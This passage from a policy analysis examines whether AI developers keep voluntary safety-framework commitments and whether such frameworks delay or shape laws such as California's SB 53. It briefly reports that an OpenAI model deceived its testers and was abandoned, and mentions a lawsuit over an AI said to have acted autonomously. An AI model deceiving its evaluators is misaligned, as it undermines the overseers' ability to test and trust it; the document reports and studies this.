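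It is also unclear which commitment OpenAI was keeping. The capability thresholds in its framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and nobody reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a new one. The model failed OpenAI's own alignment standard, but outsiders don't know how strict that standard is. They couldn't have detected it if OpenAI had lowered the standard slightly and gone ahead with the model.

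In August, however, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. After that, releasing a model that had deceived its testers would have been embarrassing if the results got out, as they did. A supporter of aspirational talk can reasonably claim that even this vague public statement made the release harder. OpenAI probably didn't abandon the model for publicity, even though the news came the day before it and five other companies signed a new accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The company would hardly have given up a model for one day's good press, and a newspaper made the decision public.

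OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The August pauses and the abandoned model make this believable, even though any company might like to say it about itself.

### Which account the cases favor

| Outcome | Main cases | Account it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | OpenAI's pause in work on Astra; probably GPT-6.1 Astra, though under an unpublished standard | Ambitious words improve practice |
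| Kept cheaply | Reports on what models can do; rewards for flaws that exclude jailbreaks | Neither, though the company may gain legitimacy |
| Postponed | xAI's complete framework, six months late | Neither on its own |
| Reworded | Pledges to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Words buy legitimacy |
| Broken | xAI's limit on dishonest models; the Seoul signatories that published no framework | Words buy legitimacy |
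| Disputed | GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think | Words buy legitimacy, if the critics are right |

The reworded pledges are the best evidence for the skeptics. Four companies with different owners and cultures loosened the same kind of commitment, the one that would have been most burdensome to keep. Competition is a more likely explanation than all four learning that their thresholds were in the wrong place, though one company might have. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned competitors in the clauses that let them relax their commitments.

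The cases in which keeping a commitment was expensive support Christensen and colleagues, but they all come from OpenAI in a single summer and autumn, shortly after an embarrassing incident. Each delay lasted weeks, which is consistent with both accounts. The cases are stronger evidence together, because within about two months OpenAI delayed one model, gave up another and took on a permanent monitoring expense. OpenAI had also weakened its framework the year before. A company can evidently loosen its framework and still take expensive steps that the remaining text requires, so a framework's wording is an imperfect guide to how the company will behave.

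xAI's late framework shows why a postponement says little until the company has acted. The delay ended in a document with an unusually clear limit, which fits Christensen and colleagues' favorable view of deferment, but xAI exceeded the limit within a week.

Selective disclosure makes all of this less certain. Suppose ten of a developer's models fall short of its standards in a year, and it holds back two and grants exceptions to the other eight. If it announces only the two it held back, it will look to outsiders as if it always keeps its word. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other models failed an alignment test, or by how much, so GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company will sometimes hold a model back, but not how often.

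The known breaches are a biased sample too. The Midas Project could catch xAI because the company had set a numerical limit and then published a score that exceeded it. It couldn't settle the dispute with Google, whose framework refers to a "material" increase and whose tests were private. A company that had set no limit on dishonesty, or had never run the test, would have a cleaner record than xAI even if its model were no more honest. Ranking developers by known breaches therefore tends to favor those that make fewer commitments and publish less.

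## Whether voluntary commitments delay binding law or prepare the way for it

A developer could keep every commitment in its safety framework and still leave the public worse off if legislators dropped a stronger law because of it. Researchers often call this pre-emption, but American lawyers use the same word for a federal law overriding state laws. "Forestalling regulation" is a clearer term for voluntary action that lowers the pressure for a law, whether or not the company meant it to.

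Voluntary frameworks could also bring a law closer, because legislators may find it easier to require what leading companies already do.

### The cost of winning a law

People who want a law have to learn about the problem, organize and lobby. This is worthwhile only if the law would improve on what they already have by enough to justify the money and effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can take advantage of this by restraining themselves before a campaign starts. A law may then offer too little extra benefit to be worth campaigning for.

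Suppose a law on testing AI models would be worth $50 million to the public and would cost $20 million to win. Without any safety frameworks, the public would gain $30 million on balance, so people campaign. Now suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, and its competitors publish safety frameworks that people believe are worth $35 million. A law would add only $15 million to that, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns.

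If the frameworks are worth $35 million, the public is $5 million better off than it would have been with a law, because it saved the cost of campaigning for one. But if they are worth only $10 million, the public is $20 million worse off. This loss comes from overestimating the frameworks, since people who knew their true value would see that a law could add $40 million for a cost of $20 million, and would campaign for it. Forestalling is therefore most harmful when outsiders can't judge what a framework is worth, which is mostly the case for AI.

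The example assumes that the campaign would succeed. If it had only an even chance, the public could expect to gain $25 million from it, or $5 million after subtracting its $20 million cost. The same weak frameworks, worth $10 million, would leave the public $5 million better off than the campaign would. So a weak voluntary commitment does little harm in a country where legislators were unlikely to act anyway.

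Maxwell and colleagues also examined releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one. Companies also have other motives. In the 1990s, many joined American climate programs when no serious regulation was expected, for modest benefits such as information about other companies' projects.

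If fear of a law drives voluntary commitments, they should weaken as the fear fades. Leading AI developers loosened their pledges to pause while a federal law looked unlikely, which fits that prediction. But Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision, denies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a sudden loss of hope for regulation prompted it. He thinks regulation's poor prospects were already well known by then.

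*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic paper, models the problem over time. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how fast the danger grows in the meantime.

### How people react to voluntary programs

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the theory in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. The experiments concerned environmental regulation, including a possible ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. In all three groups, relatively modest voluntary programs by companies made people less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

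The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists put in much of the effort that the theory assumes a law requires, and officials decide what goes into the law. If only voters had relaxed, committed activists could have kept campaigning and officials could have kept drafting.

These experiments are the best evidence that voluntary action can weaken demand for a law, because they isolate its effect from other political influences. However, it is easy to say you support a regulation, and people may react differently to a real bill. Christensen and colleagues could also object that such experiments capture a first impression, while their theory is about what activists do with a pledge two years later, when the company hasn't kept it.

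Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that companies' voluntary commitments can also increase public support for binding law, depending on people's politics. In two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they asked people whether they would support a law requiring a practice that companies had announced they would adopt. One possible reason for the increase is that a company's announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought of as one for the government.

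The two findings may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' own programs. Voluntary action could increase support for a law that matches it and reduce support for a stricter one. Neither study tested this directly, but if it is true, safety frameworks would help to produce a law and also to keep it weak.

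The participants in these studies were not judging AI developers. Surveys about AI suggest that three years of safety frameworks have not satisfied the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents in seven countries chose between ways of regulating AI. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

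In a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal, with 16% support. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and made respondents choose between two options on each question, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

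This counts against the simplest version of the forestalling theory, in which companies publish frameworks and the public stops worrying. But support for regulation might have been even higher without the frameworks. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI companies no longer had a significant effect on support for strong regulation once the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore matter mainly because people who trust the companies see less danger. A reassuring framework could work the same way, by creating what Wang and colleagues call the illusion that a company is taking significant action.

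A law can also poll well without having a funded campaign behind it. Someone who tells a pollster she wants an off switch may never call her representative, so a modest framework could still stop a law that most people say they want.

### How a framework can become a draft

Karnofsky promoted scaling policies partly because he expected legislators to find a protection easier to require if many major developers had already adopted it, or at least agreed that it was important. He hoped that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if the political will to reduce AI risk turned out to be strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak.

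Voluntary commitments may prepare the way for binding law. A legislator can point to a working example when a lobbyist says that a rule is impossible. Companies that already pay for a protection have less reason to fight a law requiring it, and may welcome one that makes their competitors pay too. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some companies do more than the law requires in the hope of triggering tougher regulation that will raise their rivals' costs.

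Karnofsky's argument can hold even if companies don't keep all their commitments, because legislators can learn from a framework what a rule might look like even if the company later weakens it. But the argument is strongest for protections that companies have tried. Legislators can learn very little about how a mandatory pause would work from a pledge to pause that no developer has carried out.

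### California's two bills

California provides the best test, because it considered two bills on the same subject a year apart. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill attracted massive lobbying, according to MultiState (2025). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to suggest a different approach.

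Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. One of the legislature's reasons, listed in the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

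This is strong evidence for Karnofsky's view, because the legislature treated the voluntary frameworks as a reason to pass a law when it could have treated them as a reason not to. It also fits a finding by Malhotra and colleagues that voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation most when every company took part. Some AI companies had not taken part, and the legislature used their absence to justify a rule for everyone.

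But SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, and it became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares some of these changes with what developers were already doing.

| Provision | Common among developers at the time? | Result in SB 53 |
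|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, among the leading companies | Kept |
| Publishing summaries of risk tests for new models | Partly | Kept |
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Rare | Dropped |
| Publishing risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Rare | Replaced by confidential summaries for the state |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | No | Kept, but some categories now cover only incidents that cause harm |
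| Penalties for breaking one's own framework | No | Kept, but with the maximum cut from $10 million to $1 million |

The provisions closest to existing practice survived best, as one would expect if voluntary frameworks determined how demanding the law would be. But the legislature also kept incident reports and penalties in a reduced form, although both went beyond anything in the voluntary system. Voluntary practice made some requirements easier to pass without ruling out others.

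The lobbying is enough to explain most of the weakening. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended, although some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the final changes. Members of the last association include Amazon, Google and Meta, which all publish safety frameworks. A company can promise caution in its own name while an association it helps fund opposes the law, which fits Brunsson's account of organizations that separate talk from action.

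Anthropic is the only developer listed as a supporter in the committee's analysis. Its support is weak evidence of good faith, because by then the bill mostly required things Anthropic was already doing. Support for the audits would have been stronger evidence. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors would have checked every year whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, so that enough AI auditors could set up in business.

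OpenAI came closer to using a voluntary commitment to avoid a law. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable goal, but an agreement with a federal agency could be voluntary, and under OpenAI's proposal it would have replaced a binding state rule.

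### New York and the European Union

In October 2025, MultiState described New York's RAISE Act as similar to California's SB 53 and suggested that the federal government would find it harder to override two matching state laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. One change cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

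California's minimum requirements thus spread to New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. Using that blueprint made agreement easier in New York, but it also lowered the penalties in the state's act to California's level.

The European Union's law, by contrast, didn't start from company frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Lawmakers later added a duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil that duty. Under the code, each company writes a safety framework that covers risk levels, tests, protections and who is responsible for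 them, much as the developers' own documents do.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they must show that they comply in another way. Here the companies' frameworks helped fill in the details of an existing law. This is the most favorable arrangement for Karnofsky's theory, because the frameworks could hardly have kept legislators from acting when the duty was already law. There is still the other danger, that a code will include a weak practice because every company already follows it.

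### The 2026 Joint Commitment

At the federal level, the United States has instead turned to voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement. According to Duball, President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the developers' self-policing. Duball describes the agreement as a stopgap for federal legislation.

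This agreement looks like a clear example of forestalling a law. All the leading American developers signed together, the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were "moving together as one". A president who doesn't want a law can now point to the agreement when someone asks for legislation.

But Trump already opposed a federal law, and Congress was deadlocked. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. If no law was coming, the agreement didn't delay one, and even a weak commitment was a gain. This is the case in the numerical example where the campaign would probably have failed. The agreement could still do harm later if a future Congress or a state legislature cited it as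 a reason to wait.

People who generally prefer self-regulation have welcomed the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", a phrase critics can quote if nothing follows.

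SB 53's sponsors failed to secure mandatory audits that would have begun in 2030, and a year later six companies voluntarily promised independent audits. Defenders of voluntary commitments can say that the White House obtained a promise of audits after California's legislature had given up on requiring them. Critics can answer that the companies may drop the audits at any time, whereas the bill would have obliged them to continue. Duball describes the requirements for the audits as broad, so outsiders should also ask what the auditors will examine and who will see the results.

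### Delay and weakening

A voluntary commitment can delay a law, weaken it, or both. Little evidence shows that commitments delayed California's law, which passed two years after the first safety framework. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed legislation by a year, but he objected to the bill's design, and heavy lobbying makes it hard to tell what part, if any, the frameworks played. The evidence of weakening is stronger. California's law ended up close to what the leading companies were already doing, and New York then brought its law closer to California's.

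Whether an early, weak law is better than a late, strict one depends on how long people have to wait for the strict one. Suppose California could have had a weak law that provided $2 million in benefits a year from year two, or a strict one that provided $5 million a year from year five. The weak law would have done more good until the end of year six, when both would have provided $10 million. After that, the strict law would have done more. A fast-growing danger makes the early years matter more, but it may also make the weak law obsolete sooner. Legislators can strengthen a weak law later, although they may feel that they have already dealt with the subject.

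Nobody can properly measure the effect of the frameworks without a comparison case, such as a second California where no developer had published one. The available facts fit two opposite accounts of what would have happened there. SB 1047 might have become law because legislators were more worried, or SB 53 might have failed because legislators had no working example to copy and companies would have fought harder against a completely new duty.

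One could compare how lawmakers in the same country treat different subjects. Duball notes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decision-making more than on the most advanced models. Safety frameworks may have reduced the pressure for laws about catastrophic risk, but the pattern could also be explained by the fact alone that chatbots have already caused harm that voters can understand, while catastrophic risks are still mostly predictions. A better study would follow particular provisions through many bills, recording which ones companies had already adopted, who lobbied against them and which survived. The changes to SB 53 provide some of this evidence, but only for one bill.

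### What SB 53 does to a published framework

Once a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company has a new reason to be careful about what it writes. SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, protections, security for model weights, the use of outside testers and the risks of models that only their staff use. The law sets no standard for any of these subjects. A developer must explain how it defines a dangerous capability, for example, but can choose any threshold.

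The developer must then comply with the framework. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have helped with some earlier unexplained revisions, such as Google DeepMind's. But the law doesn't forbid a developer from weakening a commitment, and "we changed this because our competitors did" seems to count as a justification.

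The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A firm that says "We test every model before release" but tests only half of them could therefore be breaking the law, if the tests concern catastrophic risk. Its communications staff may have believed the statement, but the firm would struggle to show that the mistake was reasonable if it had the true figure in its own files.

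Legal duties also help with a weakness in the theory of aspirational talk, which is that it depends on people seeing the gap between words and practice. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a substantial danger or a violation of the law, and developers may not use contracts to silence them. In the Larkfield example, the testers who know the true figures could now report a broken pledge. Contractors lost this protection during negotiations over the bill, and an engineer in another department may not have it either.

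The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Larkfield would have to spend $12 million to have outsiders test four more models a year. If it had pledged those tests and skipped them, and a court counted four violations, it would pay at most $4 million. The fine alone wouldn't make testing the cheaper choice, but a public lawsuit might also frighten customers and investors, which could cost more than the fine.

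The law took effect in January 2026, and the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex a month later shows what the two sides might argue in such a lawsuit. The attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's framework required protections the company hadn't applied, and OpenAI would reply that the text was ambiguous. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI's sincerity about what it had meant would not be a complete defense. A judge would have to decide what the framework required, which no outsider could do under the voluntary system.

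According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud act, and cites SB 53 to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. From January 2027, state agencies must publish yearly reports on serious incidents and employee complaints. The reports will contain only anonymous, combined data, so they may show how often problems occur without revealing which developers had them.

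### Whether penalties discourage ambitious promises

A law that enforces whatever each company writes in its own safety framework gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield pledges outside tests of all eight of its models and arranges seven, while a competitor writes that outside experts "may" test its models and arranges none. Larkfield has broken its framework and could face a penalty, but its more careless competitor has not.

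Regulators could further discourage ambitious commitments. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that officials may demand more from companies that present themselves as environmentally responsible. If California's attorney general treated AI companies the same way, the most ambitious frameworks would be the riskiest for firms to publish, because they would give the state the most to check.

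The small penalty limits this problem, but it also weakens enforcement of the law. A company is unlikely to give up a useful pledge to avoid a possible $1 million fine. Its lawyers may still object, especially before it sells shares, when it has to tell investors about legal risks. They can usually resolve their objection by changing "will" to "may", with no loss to the company.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has led developers to soften their commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but Karnofsky gives other reasons for the change. OpenAI had added its escape clause in April 2025, months before the bill passed. And most frameworks were full of vague phrases before any state could enforce them. The law may have given developers one more reason to soften their commitments, but they were already doing so.

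Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting a minimum for everyone. If the law required outside tests of every powerful model, the competitor couldn't avoid them by writing "may", and Larkfield would lose nothing by pledging what it had to do anyway. Larkfield could then add goals above the minimum. SB 53 sets such a minimum for reporting by requiring all large developers to publish certain information, but it doesn't set one for the protections themselves.

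### Two sets of documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework that may satisfy some legal requirements but isn't meant to cover all of them. Anthropic uses separate documents where the law requires more or something different. For example, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a broad, ordinary sense, and a separate compliance framework deals with SB 53's definition. That definition covers only certain kinds of incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

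A good argument for this arrangement is that a company can write a goal it may miss without turning every miss into a violation. Engineers can revise a research plan without asking lawyers whether they have changed a legal document. Anthropic can also consider dangers that fall outside the statute. If the law forced everything into one document, the company might include only what it was certain to achieve, and outsiders would lose the ambitious goals that Christensen and colleagues consider useful.

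But a developer could also protect its goals by labelling them clearly in the same framework as its promises, since missing a labelled goal wouldn't by itself breach the framework. Most of Anthropic's Roadmap goals would therefore probably be safe even in a document that the state could enforce.

The separation matters more for definite promises. Anthropic's voluntary policy promises regular Risk Reports and protections at least as strong as its present ones. The attorney general could enforce these promises if the company's compliance framework also contained them. If the framework contained only weaker versions, the company could break the stronger promises and argue that it had complied with the only document the law covers. SB 53 might not allow that argument, because it defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which the voluntary policy seems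 to be. A court would have to decide whether a company can choose which of its documents the law applies to.

Even if Anthropic won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to its voluntary policy, because the ban covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk wherever it says it. Anthropic could miss a Roadmap goal without penalty, but it could be penalized for knowingly making a false report that it had met the goal. This roughly separates honest aspirations from lies, and it gives outsiders some protection without punishing developers for setting ambitious goals.

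Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties oversaw all the leading developers and decided whether their safety arguments were good enough. Until such oversight exists, outsiders can compare Anthropic's voluntary policy with its compliance framework. Goals that appear only in the voluntary policy are no cause for concern, but outsiders have reason to ask about any definite promise missing from the framework, because the company could remove most of the doubt by copying it there.
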